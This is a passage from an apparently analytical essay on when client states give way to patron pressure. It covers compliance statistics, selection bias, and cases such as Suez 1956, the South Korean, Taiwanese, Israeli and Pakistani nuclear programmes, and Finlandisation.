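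Whether the patron could act alone also mattered. Elias (2013), the dissertation that preceded the book *The Critical Ally*, reports two counterintuitive results. When both governments wanted a policy that the patron could carry out alone, the client often left the work to the patron. When the client disliked a policy that the patron could carry out alone, the client had a reason to take part, because the patron would otherwise go ahead without it. So a refusal doesn't always mean that the client disagreed, and a patron that can bypass its client may get more cooperation on policies the client dislikes.

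Elias found that how often clients complied made little difference to who won. The patrons' advice was not always good, and a government strong enough to fight its own war, such as Sri Lanka's, could safely ignore it. This makes it harder to treat refusal as a mistake by governments that didn't understand how much they needed help.

The rate of one third comes from unusual relationships, in which a break would have badly hurt both sides. A patron that could end the relationship with little harm to itself might get its way more often. But these clients were fighting for survival, and a client in less danger might feel freer to refuse.

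### Nuclear weapons

Few demands affect a state's security more than a demand to forgo nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s, after Congress wrote penalties into law, the United States began to threaten sanctions more credibly against countries that tried to build nuclear weapons. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied the effects using a worldwide sample from 1950 to 2000 and a list of imposed US sanctions. Miller's measure of dependence covered economic ties and reliance on the United States for security.

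Miller found that countries that depended heavily on the United States had become much less likely to start a programme. The governments that went ahead anyway were mostly isolated ones with little to lose, and these were the ones the United States sanctioned. Sanctions rarely stopped a programme that was already running, so the policy was a failure if judged only by the countries sanctioned.

According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980. After 1980, only Iran and Iraq did, and neither depended much on the United States. If about as many countries would otherwise have started programmes in the next twenty years, and if the threat of sanctions explains the entire decline, that threat stopped roughly four out of five.

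That figure is best treated as an upper limit, because other things changed at the same time. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), several scholars reviewed Miller's later book on the subject. They mostly accepted that the threat of sanctions had worked, but Julia Macdonald pointed out that the countries exporting nuclear technology had begun to restrict sales in the mid-1970s, which would have made a programme harder to start regardless of US threats. Andrew Coe argued that the Soviet Union had also worked with the United States to stop the spread of the bomb. If so, some of the decline was due to both superpowers and is little evidence of how a client responds to its own patron.

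Some dependent states, such as South Korea and Taiwan, ended nuclear weapons programmes they had already begun. Miller, in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, found that a credible threat could stop a running programme if the country depended on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. A government that expected sanctions and started anyway had already decided it could bear them.

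A threat also needs a believable promise that the client will be left alone if it complies, as Miller argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its leader. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran although Iran was keeping to its nuclear agreement. Other governments could reasonably conclude that giving way wouldn't protect them, however dependent they were.

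### Cheap and costly concessions

The studies differ in what they count as dependence and what they count as success:

| Study | Cases | Measure of dependence | What the study measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kuziemko and Werker | Developing countries, 1946–2001 | None | US aid to Security Council members | 59% more aid during a term |
| Dreher and colleagues | 143 countries, 1973–2002 | US aid as a share of GDP | Agreement with the US in General Assembly votes | About 20 points more agreement for programme aid worth 10% of GDP |
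| Sislin | 191 US attempts, 1950–1992 | US share of the recipient's arms | Success of attempts to use arms as influence | Success more likely when the US share was larger |
| Elias | 460 requests in five wars | None for the client | Compliance with the patron's requests | One third full, one third partial, one third none |
| Miller | Worldwide sample, 1950–2000 | Economic and security ties to the US | Nuclear weapons programmes | Dependent states less likely to start; running programmes rarely stopped |

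Sislin's result on foreign policy fits the expectation that clients give way on minor matters and resist on vital ones, since a government can usually change its position abroad without threatening its hold on power at home. The General Assembly results fit less well. Votes there are about the easiest favour a client can do, yet ordinary amounts of aid hardly changed them. The effect was larger on the votes that the United States cared about, so the weak effect on the others may be partly because it didn't press very hard on them.

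The nuclear results fit worst of all. Nuclear weapons can matter more to a state's survival than almost anything else, but dependent states seem to have given up the option of building them fairly often. One likely reason is that the United States already provided the protection a bomb was meant to give. A government that lost its protector while trying to build a bomb could be in more danger for years, and might never finish the bomb.

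What compliance requires also seems to matter. A government that decides not to start a nuclear programme doesn't have to dismiss any scientists or write off any money, and may not have to admit that it considered one. A wartime government asked to reform its army has to act to comply, often against its own supporters, and can refuse by doing nothing. This may explain more of the difference between Miller's results and Elias's than the importance of the issue does.

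Newer research suggests that the kind of client matters as well. *Interstate Patronage and Client State Repression* (Turner 2024) estimated how much patronage the United States gave every country from 1946 to 2010, combining economic, military and political support, and examined whether governments with more support used more violence against their own people. American patronage was associated with better human rights in autocratic clients but worse human rights in democratic ones, a difference that an average over all clients would have hidden.

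Turner's results show that patronage can change how a government treats its own citizens, a subject on which governments usually resent outside interference. But the results don't give a compliance rate, because the United States didn't always ask its clients to be less repressive and sometimes had reasons to overlook their repression.

Clients can also have less to lose than it seems. Adam Casey studied autocratic clients between 1946 and 2010 and found that American, British and French support was not associated with longer survival in power, while Soviet support was. According to PoliSciData's *Soviet Support, Not Western Backing, Kept Authoritarian Regimes Afloat*, a summary of the study, the Soviet Union was better at protecting its clients from military coups. If Western support did little to keep a ruler in office, the threat to withdraw it was weaker than one would expect from the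 sums of money involved.

### Why the rates mislead

All these studies have trouble with selection, which means that the cases a researcher can see are not typical of all the cases that matter. Suppose that a patron has 100 clients and wants all of them to follow a certain policy:

| Clients | Number | What the patron does | What the client does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agree with the policy already | 50 | Nothing | Follows it |
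| Disagree, but expect to be punished | 30 | Nothing | Follows it |
| Disagree, and give in when punished | 5 | Imposes a penalty | Follows it |
| Disagree, and hold out | 15 | Imposes a penalty | Refuses |

If 50 of a patron's 100 clients disagree with its policy, and 35 of those change their behaviour because of the patron, its true success rate is 70 percent. A researcher who looks at all 100 clients would find that 85 follow the policy and might wrongly conclude that the patron is extremely powerful. A researcher who looks only at penalties would find that they worked in 5 cases out of 20 and wrongly conclude that the patron is rather weak.

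The first researcher mistakenly counted clients that agreed with the patron anyway. Dreher and colleagues found no good evidence that Japanese aid bought any votes, even though the countries they studied voted with Japan 51 percent of the time and with the United States only 22 percent of the time. Those countries voted with Japan more often because its positions were closer to theirs.

The usual definition of a client can lead to the same mistake, because compliance is one of the four traits it requires. Turner gives voting with the United States at the UN as an example of compliance. Anyone who chose client states by that definition and then counted their UN votes would find plenty of compliance, because the definition already excludes most of the states that refused.

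The second researcher missed the threats that worked without the patron having to carry them out. Miller found the same error in earlier judgements of nuclear sanctions. The patron also penalised the clients most likely to resist, so the penalties looked less effective than they would have been against a typical client.

In real life, it's very hard to tell the 50 clients that agreed from the 30 that were afraid, because both groups follow the policy without being threatened. If all 80 had agreed from the start, the patron changed the behaviour of only 5 of the 20 clients that disagreed, or 25 percent. If none of the 80 had agreed, it changed the behaviour of 85 out of 100. The visible facts fit any rate between 25 and 85 percent, and counting more cases of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range. A researcher would need to know what the clients wanted before the patron got involved.

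Elias's figures suffer less from this problem than most, because the documents record what patrons asked for, including requests that never became public disputes. But the local government also wanted some of the things patrons requested, so complying was not always a concession. The documents also can't show requests that the patron never made, either because the client was already doing what it wanted or because everyone knew the client would refuse.

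### What rate to expect

Elias's rate of one third is the best starting point for estimating how often a client gives way to an open demand on an important matter. It is based on specific requests with recorded responses, and it was similar in wars fought by very different patrons. The rate could still be much lower or higher for a client that didn't want to do what the patron asked.

If the local governments already favoured 20 out of every 100 requests and met all of those in full, they fully met only about 13 of the remaining 80, or 16 percent. The 20 is a guess, and the real correction could be smaller because clients sometimes left the patron to pursue aims they shared. Counting partial compliance as giving way raises the overall rate to two thirds. The right figure is probably lower than that because, although some partial compliance is a real concession, some is a polite way of refusing.

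A reasonable range for how often clients give way to open demands is therefore about 15 to 65 percent, with one third as the best single guess. This range is a judgement based mostly on one set of wars, not a statistical confidence interval. The higher end is more likely when the client has no other supplier and the patron could easily do without the client, and the lower end when the patron also needs the client or wants it to abandon something it has already started.

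No comparable range exists for clients that change course before anyone makes a demand. Miller's evidence suggests that this can happen often when the client is very dependent and the threat is clear, but no one knows how many governments were tempted and held back.

With a range this wide, a few cases can't settle much. Suppose five clients in a row refuse an open demand, and their decisions are independent. This would happen 44 percent of the time if the true rate of giving way were 15 percent, 13 percent of the time if it were one third, and less than 1 percent of the time if it were 65 percent. Five refusals would be good evidence against the top of the range, but they would hardly help distinguish a rate of one third from a rate of 15 percent.

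## Client states under open pressure: who gave way and who refused

An average such as Elias's one third can't explain why one client gives way and another refuses. The most useful cases for explaining that are ones where the patron and the demand are nearly the same. Between 1963 and 1990 the United States pressed Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan over work that could lead to nuclear weapons. All four governments thought the work might one day save their country, and all wanted American weapons, money or protection. South Korea and Taiwan gave way, while Israel and Pakistan got the bomb. Britain's retreat from Suez in 1956 wasn't about nuclear weapons, but it shows that open pressure can work within weeks.

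### Britain at Suez

In July 1956 Egypt took over the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain, France and Israel planned to win back control by force. Israel invaded the Sinai on 29 October, and British and French forces attacked two days later. The United States opposed the war and demanded a ceasefire, then the withdrawal of all foreign troops.

Boughton (2001) explains in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* that Britain's weak point was its currency. The government had fixed the pound at $2.80, so whenever traders sold pounds, the Bank of England had to buy them with its dollar reserves. The Bank tried to keep at least $2 billion because it assumed traders would see anything lower as a sign of coming devaluation. Once the fighting began, the reserves fell much faster.

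Harold Macmillan, the British finance minister, had counted on the Americans for a loan, or at least for their backing at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). George Humphrey, the US Treasury Secretary, replied that Britain would get support when it was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". The United States refused new help when Britain badly needed it, but took away nothing Britain already had.

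Britain had alternatives, but they were poor. It could have drawn a modest sum from the IMF more or less by right, though anything larger needed American support. It could also have kept its troops in Egypt and let the pound fall. A weaker pound would have made oil, which Britain had to buy in dollars, more expensive while the canal was closed, and other countries might have stopped holding their reserves in pounds.

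Macmillan had to announce on 4 December that the reserves had fallen below $2 billion. Just before that, the cabinet gave way and set 22 December as the deadline for a full withdrawal. On 3 December Humphrey, who had been warning that a large loan could cause a run on the IMF itself, abruptly proposed a $1.3 billion package. The cabinet's concession was permanent, and Egypt reopened the canal under its own control the following April.

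Money was probably not the only reason the war ended. Britain had accepted a ceasefire on 6 November under both financial and diplomatic pressure, and the two are hard to separate. France and Israel also withdrew, although neither faced a serious run on its currency. But Britain promised to leave one day before the announcement about the reserves, and that timing is hard to explain without the threat to the pound.

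Britain was also an unusual client. It was a great power with a current-account surplus, and it depended acutely on the United States for only one thing, for a few weeks. A measure of dependence taken that summer would not have shown this.

### South Korea's French plant

Park Chung-hee, South Korea's military ruler, started a secret nuclear weapons project in the early 1970s. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, cites research by Se Young Jang that traces Park's decision largely to 1970, when the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 US troops in South Korea. Park feared the rest might follow. South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France to separate plutonium for a bomb from used reactor fuel.

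The United States demanded that South Korea cancel the purchase. In September 1975 the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, refused, saying that the plant was for research and that Japan was doing the same thing. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, rejected the comparison because Japan "was not on the DMZ", the heavily guarded strip between the two Koreas, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023).

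Lodal and Elliott, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council*, described a plan to first warn South Korea that it could lose American help with civilian nuclear power, most immediately a loan for Kori-2, its second American-built reactor. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) reports that American officials later told South Korean ministers directly that the weapons programme endangered the alliance itself.

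South Korea might have turned to other countries, but the United States approached them first. Canada was selling it a reactor and made the sale conditional on assurances that it would not build the reprocessing plant. France had little reason to fight for the plant contract. Burr reports that a French official told the Americans that "there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales", and that France would accept a cancellation if someone reimbursed the French company's costs. By going ahead, South Korea would have risked its reactors, its loans and American protection for a plant that the seller was willing to give up.

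By December 1975 the South Koreans were asking what nuclear help they would get if they cancelled. They ended the talks with France in January 1976, and Park suspended the whole weapons project that December. Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had struck a "knockout blow", according to the National Security Archive's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

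Some historians think this gives the United States too much credit. *Falling-out of nuclear suppliers* describes their view that Park was always willing to stop for a price and delayed to raise it. The South Koreans' question in December 1975 fits this reading. Hayes and Moon add that the project had performed badly and that South Korea had no immediate need for a bomb. The United States had also reassured Park, most dramatically in August 1976, when it sent bombers and warships towards North Korea after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans. But in September 1975, before the United States applied its full pressure, South Korea had flatly refused without asking for a price. The pressure probably led South Korea to negotiate, and the reassurance probably made the result easier to accept.

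South Korea never bought the plant, but it kept its wider ambitions after that concession. It resumed work on missiles in September 1977, after President Carter had ordered American nuclear weapons and more troops out of the country (Carter later dropped the troop withdrawal). Lanoszka (2018) notes in *Atomic Assurance* that South Korea continued to break the rules on nuclear material into the early 1980s.

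### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan depended on the United States even more than South Korea did. Mainland China claimed the island and had tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. Foreign companies were willing to discuss selling Taiwan nuclear technology, but no country besides the United States was likely to defend it.

*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) documents a series of American demands and Taiwanese promises. In 1973 American officials warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk, and Taiwan's foreign minister assured them that the government had "definitely dropped" the idea of buying a reprocessing plant. In September 1976, after new evidence of secret work, Taiwan promised to do nothing further related to reprocessing. About four months later the Americans learned that a Taiwanese research institute was in touch with a Dutch company about reprocessing technology.

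The Carter administration then asked Taiwan to go much further by stopping its research reactor, handing over its plutonium and consulting the United States about any research that might help to make a bomb. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo agreed in April 1977. Taiwan shut the reactor and a suspect laboratory, and told most of the institute's staff that the reactor was closed for routine maintenance. By the summer of 1978 American inspectors suspected that a military institute was secretly enriching uranium, which is another route to a bomb. Chiang made a further promise and complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

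American officials rarely had to spell out a threat to Taiwan. Taiwan was building nuclear power stations, and a 1978 law allowed the president to stop nuclear exports to a country that broke its agreements. The larger threat was the loss of American protection, which was already happening for other reasons. The United States was preparing to recognise the government in Beijing, and in 1979 it did so and let its defence treaty with Taiwan expire.

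Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme finally ended in 1988. According to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear engineer, had been passing information to the CIA since 1984. The CIA took Chang and his family to the United States in January 1988, the month President Chiang died. American officials now had proof that Taiwan couldn't deny, and they pressed the new president, Lee Teng-hui, to cooperate. American specialists supervised the dismantling of a plutonium plant and the removal of the reactor's fuel. It is unclear exactly what the officials threatened, because Burr was still waiting for the records in 2007.

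Taiwan's promise of September 1976 lasted about four months, and its reactor shutdown of 1977 about a year, but its concession of 1988 has held. The earlier promises were also easier to make than they looked. According to Cheung, Taiwan wanted to be able to build nuclear bombs quickly but did not plan to stockpile them. So its leaders could truthfully say they were not building weapons while its scientists prepared to build them.

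### Israel and the inspectors

Israel built its reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help. Few people, even in the two governments, knew that there was a six-storey plant for separating plutonium beneath the site. When the United States discovered the reactor in 1960, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion said it was for research. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) reports that he also told the American ambassador that "we are not a satellite of America".

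President Kennedy demanded regular American inspections. In July 1963 he wrote to Israel's new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if the United States did not get reliable information about Israel's nuclear work. The National Security Archive's *The Kennedy/Ben Gurion/Eshkol Nuclear Exchange* describes this as, in effect, an ultimatum.

Eshkol allowed the inspections Kennedy had asked for, but Israel defeated their purpose by deceiving the inspectors. Before each visit, staff at Dimona spent weeks disguising parts of the site. Israel finished its plutonium reprocessing plant there by 1965 and began producing plutonium for weapons in 1966. In April 1967 an American team reported categorically that Dimona had no reprocessing plant. Israel assembled two or three nuclear devices just before the war that June.

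In 1963 Israel could also take some risk, because France supplied both the reactor and most of its combat aircraft. That changed when France cut off arms sales in 1967 and Israel turned to the United States for Phantom jets. The American threat would therefore have been strongest in 1968 and 1969, when Israel already had the bomb.

Burr and Cohen (2014) describe how Pentagon leaders in the Nixon administration proposed to hold up the Phantom jets unless Israel stopped its weapons work and signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Nixon overruled them. In September 1969 he and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding that Israel could keep its weapons programme as long as the programme stayed secret. No written record of the understanding seems to exist. In February 1970 Israel told Kissinger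 that it would not sign the treaty, and the White House soon ended the US visits to Dimona, according to documents at the National Security Archive.

Haaretz's *Newly declassified documents reveal how U.S. agreed to Israel’s nuclear program* (2014) accurately describes Israel's position before the 1969 meeting as a three-part refusal. But Israel did not defy a threat that year, because Nixon had decided not to make one. The real test of open pressure came in 1963, when Israel formally complied but evaded the demands in practice. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so the 1969 understanding has lasted for more than half a century.

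### Pakistan and the war next door

Pakistan sought both plutonium and enriched uranium for a bomb. It ordered a reprocessing plant from France to obtain the plutonium, but Carter persuaded the French to cancel the sale in August 1978, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. and Pakistan at the Crossroads*. Carter thus bypassed Pakistan, which had not agreed to give up the plant. The programme continued because Pakistan was also building a uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta.

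The United States wanted Pakistan to stop that work too. In January 1979 the American ambassador apparently showed Pakistan's ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, satellite photographs of Kahuta, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*. American law forbade aid to countries that were enriching uranium for weapons, and in April 1979 the United States suspended all its aid to Pakistan except food.

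Pakistan continued its nuclear work despite losing aid. According to the Heritage Foundation, it accepted the loss calmly and was angrier in 1980, when the United States kept selling uranium to India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974. Pakistan had fought three wars with India and had lost East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, in the last of them. It also had China as a second patron. Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option* describes declassified papers that show the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping urging Washington to support Pakistan despite its nuclear work.

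After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan to pass weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress and the Reagan administration gave Pakistan a five-year exemption from the law. The administration still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme, and in July 1982 it sent General Vernon Walters to confront Zia in secret with evidence of Pakistani attempts to buy nuclear technology. One worry, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, was that publicity could endanger the aid. The United States therefore had a reason to keep the programme quiet even as it warned Pakistan about it.

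From 1985 another law, the Pressler amendment, required the US president to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Aid continued until 1990, when the United States concluded, soon after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, that Pakistan was developing nuclear weapons and cut the aid off again, as Dawn's *US found Zia ul Haq most patriotic liar on nukes* recounts. American officials had known about the programme for years, but their main reason for overlooking it had ended with the war.

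Pakistan refused this time as well, and in 1998 it tested nuclear weapons days after India did. Its government rightly thought that it could outlast American anger. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2001, when it again needed Pakistan for a war in Afghanistan.

### Fear of losing the patron

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the political scientist Glenn Snyder offered one explanation of who gives way. Every ally fears both abandonment, in which its partner leaves the alliance or fails to help in a crisis, and entrapment, in which its partner drags it into a conflict over something it doesn't care about. Protecting against one increases the risk of the other. A state that supports its ally firmly is less likely to lose it, but the ally may then take more risks and draw the state into its quarrels. Holding back reduces that danger but may leave the state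 alone.

Whether a state fears abandonment or entrapment more depends largely on how much each side needs the alliance. A very dependent client fears abandonment more, so it should go along with its patron. The patron can manage without the client, so it worries more about entrapment and can threaten to leave. Suez fits this pattern well. The United States did not want to share the blame for an attack on Egypt, and Britain could not face a currency crisis without American help.

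South Korea fits the pattern badly because Park's fear of abandonment by the United States had opposite effects. It was a main reason he started the weapons project, and a few years later it helped make him suspend it.

The difference may be whether the client thinks obedience will help. In 1970 Park objected to the troop withdrawal, and the United States went ahead anyway. Nothing South Korea offered seemed to make the United States stay, so it made sense for South Korea to prepare to defend itself alone. But in 1976 it could keep its reactors, its loan and its alliance by giving up one plant.

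### Threats and assurances

Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that allies give up nuclear weapons when a patron both threatens to leave if they build a bomb and assures them that it will stay if they stop. Many scholars had thought that a promise of protection was enough, but in Gerzhoy's view no client can be certain that its patron will keep the promise. Whether the threat and assurance work depends on how much the client relies on the patron's military.

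Gerzhoy tests the theory on West Germany between 1954 and 1969. Its leaders were interested in a bomb even though the country hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops and American nuclear weapons. They backed away under American threats and assurances. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the case convincing and repeats Gerzhoy's figure that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Miller mainly objects that the theory leaves unclear how much assurance is enough. When the Johnson administration dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, West Germany became interested in its own weapons again, although the American troops were still there.

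Lanoszka doubts the theory more deeply. If fear of abandonment makes a client want a nuclear bomb, threatening to abandon it should make it want one more. Lanoszka thinks threatening the client's economy or technology supply works better. South Korea's case partly supports both views, because the United States threatened the reactor loan first and the alliance later. At Suez the threat was entirely financial.

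Taiwan is harder for Gerzhoy's account to explain. It depended on American arms, but the United States could hardly assure it of lasting protection while preparing to end the defence treaty. On Gerzhoy's account, the pressure should therefore have failed. In the 1970s it partly did, as Taiwan kept making promises and evading them. But in 1988, nine years after the United States had broken off diplomatic relations, Taiwan gave up the programme for good. The United States still sold it weapons, so Taiwan had some reason to comply. The clear change was that the Americans now had an informant. Good information may have made up for weak assurance, because Taiwan could no longer hide it when it broke its promises.

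### When the patron needs the client

Robert Keohane's article *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971) explains why a patron often doesn't press at all. Keohane described three ways small allies got what they wanted from the United States. They could bargain with it directly, for instance over military bases. They could work with a part of the American government that had its own reasons to help them, such as the armed forces or an aid agency. Or they could appeal to American voters and interest groups. All three worked better because American leaders believed they needed allies everywhere to contain communism.

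Pakistan in the 1980s fits the pattern Keohane's article describes. It controlled the supply route to the Afghan resistance, so the Reagan administration defended aid to Pakistan against critics in Congress. The U.S. Code's *Assistance to Pakistan* described security assistance as a response to the Soviet presence in Afghanistan. Pakistan lost most of its influence when the Soviets withdrew.

Israel's case is less clear. Kissinger acknowledged in 1969 that the nuclear question was also "political", as one would expect from Keohane's account of domestic supporters. But Burr and Cohen stress how little evidence there is about Nixon's reasons. He may have thought that a secret Israeli bomb did the United States no great harm, in which case Israel would not have needed much influence.

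A client's supporters can help it only if they care more about the client than about the patron's demand. Taiwan had long had energetic supporters in Congress, and Keohane's theory suggests that some of them would have protected it. But when the Senate held hearings on its nuclear work in 1976, Senator Clifford Case observed that "we've ridden the ROC quite hard on this one" (the ROC is the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name), and the senators mostly seemed satisfied. Congress was as worried about nuclear weapons as the State Department was, and the president wanted better relations with Beijing.

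### Conditions and inducements

Walter Ladwig's *The Forgotten Front* (2017) examines how a patron should use aid once it has decided to press a client. Ladwig compares inducements, where the patron gives aid first in the hope that the client will respond, with conditions, where the patron withholds aid until the client acts. The cases are three governments that the United States helped to fight rebels.

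In the Philippines in 1950, the United States made a large programme of economic aid conditional on new tax and minimum-wage laws, and the Philippine Congress passed them. In South Vietnam in 1961, the Kennedy administration asked Ngo Dinh Diem for reforms but increased its aid without insisting on them, and Diem largely ignored the requests. In El Salvador, death squads linked to the army were killing civilians. Vice President George Bush visited in December 1983 and warned that aid was at risk if the government didn't act against the officers involved, and the killings fell. Ladwig concludes that aid with conditions works better than aid given freely, because a client that already has the money has no need to change.

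Pakistan looks like a clear exception. In 1979 and 1990 the United States set a condition and carried out its threat, but won no concession. One reason is that Pakistan's leaders thought they needed a nuclear bomb against India, whereas a minimum wage threatened no one's survival. Another is that the condition soon stopped being believable, since the United States exempted Pakistan from it in 1981.

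But some of the conditions may have worked. When Congress agreed to resume aid in 1981, one of the terms it added was that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a nuclear device, according to the National Security Archive. Pakistan did not test one until 1998, long after the aid had ended. It may simply not have wanted to test before India tested again. Still, avoiding a test demanded little of Pakistan and was easy for the United States to observe, while stopping the enrichment plant would have demanded much more and been harder to observe. A patron that sets a narrow condition has a better chance of being obeyed, though it may ask for the wrong thing, as Kennedy did at Dimona.

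### When dependent clients gave way

Each theory explains some of the cases, and the exceptions suggest four conditions that favour giving way:

1. The client could neither replace what the patron threatened to withhold nor do without it for long.
2. The patron wanted this concession more than anything else it could get from the client.
3. The patron could find out whether the client had really complied.
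4. The client had good reason to expect continued or renewed support if it did comply.

| Case | Hard to replace or do without | Patron put the demand first | Patron could check | Support likely to follow | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, 1956 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Withdrew for good |
| Israel, 1963 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Admitted inspectors and deceived them |
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Dropped the plant; resumed some other work |
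| Taiwan, 1976–78 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Doubtful | Promised and evaded |
| Pakistan, 1979 | No | For about two years | Partly | Doubtful | Refused |
| Taiwan, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Gave up the programme |
| Pakistan, 1990 | Costly but bearable | Yes | Partly | Doubtful | Refused |

The first two conditions seem to decide whether a client agrees to anything. Both held each time for Britain, South Korea and Taiwan. They never both held at once for Pakistan, which could bear the loss of aid even when the United States put its nuclear demand first. The other two conditions have more to do with whether the client keeps its word. Taiwan was at least as dependent in 1976 as in 1988, but when inspectors returned, they found it had broken its first promises.

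The pattern rests on seven episodes from five countries, and with four conditions to choose from, at least one was likely to fit by chance. We also judge the first condition partly in hindsight. Pakistan's loss of aid in 1990 looks bearable mainly because we know Pakistan endured it. The second condition is easier to judge in advance. It was already clear in 1981 that the United States needed Pakistan for the war in Afghanistan, and that American nuclear demands on Pakistan would probably have to wait.

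How far a client had already got affected the outcome less than one might expect. It mattered for South Korea, which gave way before receiving its plant, and for Israel, which refused and already had its first devices when the United States supplied its jets. But Britain gave way when it already had troops in Egypt, and Taiwan gave way when it was close to being able to build a bomb.

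## How client states changed policy without being told to

Archives record what the United States demanded of Britain, South Korea and Taiwan, so those governments were almost certainly responding to pressure. Clients also change policy when the patron has asked for nothing. A government may guess what its patron wants and do it in advance, which is called anticipatory compliance. Trade or aid may strengthen people inside the client who want what the patron wants. Or a government may owe so much that it can't afford the policy it would have chosen, even if its creditors only want their money back.

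### Finland's guesses about Moscow

Finland is the best-known case of anticipatory compliance, which is often called Finlandisation. West German conservatives made the word popular in the late 1960s by using it to attack Chancellor Willy Brandt's policy of better relations with the Soviet bloc. According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a history of the idea, their use of the word revealed more about their fears than about Finland.

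Finland had fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944 and stayed independent. A 1948 treaty required it to resist any attack by Germany or Germany's allies on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory, with Soviet help if necessary. The treaty also required the two governments to hold talks if such an attack threatened. Finnish policy aimed above all to avoid those talks, according to *From Finlandisation and post-Finlandisation to the end of Finlandisation?* (2022), presumably because they could have ended with Soviet troops in the country. Finland mostly needed its patron to leave it alone, and no other country could offer that.

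The treaty also barred each side from interfering in the other's internal affairs. But in 1958 the Soviet Union objected to a new Finnish coalition. The coalition included conservatives and right-wing Social Democrats but left out the communist-led party, the largest group in parliament. The Soviet Union recalled its ambassador and held up trade talks. President Urho Kekkonen soon gave in, the coalition fell, and a government acceptable to Moscow took over in January 1959. Kekkonen's predecessor, Juho Kusti Paasikivi, had kept a Social Democratic government in office from 1949 to 1951 despite constant Soviet criticism.

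Soviet pressure on Finland in the 1958 crisis was still open, or close to it. It's also unclear how much Kekkonen conceded, because he disliked the coalition himself.

In 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union sent Finland a note calling for the talks that Finland had been trying to avoid. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, a presidential election was due within months, and President Kekkonen seemed at risk of losing to the conservative candidate, Olavi Honka. Kekkonen met the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Novosibirsk, and the Soviet Union dropped its request. Honka withdrew, and Kekkonen stayed in office until the early 1980s.

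Historians disagree about whether the crisis was genuine. Hannu Rautkallio and other critics think Kekkonen arranged the note to show that only he could handle Moscow, while his biographer Juhani Suomi defends him. Either way, Finnish politicians could see that their careers might depend on whether Moscow trusted them, or on whether Kekkonen said it did.

From the late 1960s, Finns themselves did much to keep their politics acceptable to Moscow. In the 1970s three non-socialist parties stayed out of government for what politicians called "general reasons", meaning that Moscow or President Kekkonen would not accept them. One was the conservative National Coalition, which had its best election result yet in 1979. The two main figures at the Soviet embassy seem to have disagreed about the party. The ambassador probably wrote a *Pravda* article against it before the election, while the other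 would apparently have accepted it in government. Finland may therefore have excluded the party to satisfy a wish that the Soviet Union didn't clearly hold.

Publishers and journalists were careful too. A 1948 change to the criminal law allowed up to two years in prison for slandering a foreign state, if the president chose to press charges. In 1963 a leading Helsinki publisher brought out Solzhenitsyn's *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich* with a cover that showed one letter made of barbed wire. In the 1970s the same firm turned down *The Gulag Archipelago*. The Soviet invasion of 1939 gradually became taboo in public, and schoolbooks changed accordingly.

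The media historian Esko Salminen distinguishes passive self-censorship, which came from a real fear of Soviet reprisals, from active self-censorship, which people practised for political advantage. Only the passive kind is strictly anticipatory compliance, because a politician who called a rival anti-Soviet to get ahead was using Soviet influence more than yielding to it.

### Whether accommodation kept Finland independent

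In return, Finland kept its market economy, its Nordic welfare state and its own army, which repeatedly turned down Soviet proposals for joint exercises. In 1973 it signed a free-trade agreement with the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, and balanced it with a largely symbolic agreement with the Soviet trade bloc. Kekkonen said in 1977 that "our entire post-war foreign policy has been Finlandized policy", and that Finns were satisfied with the results.

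Finns also defended their silence about the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Western governments condemned both invasions but were not going to send troops, and Finns argued that more condemnation would not have helped the victims.

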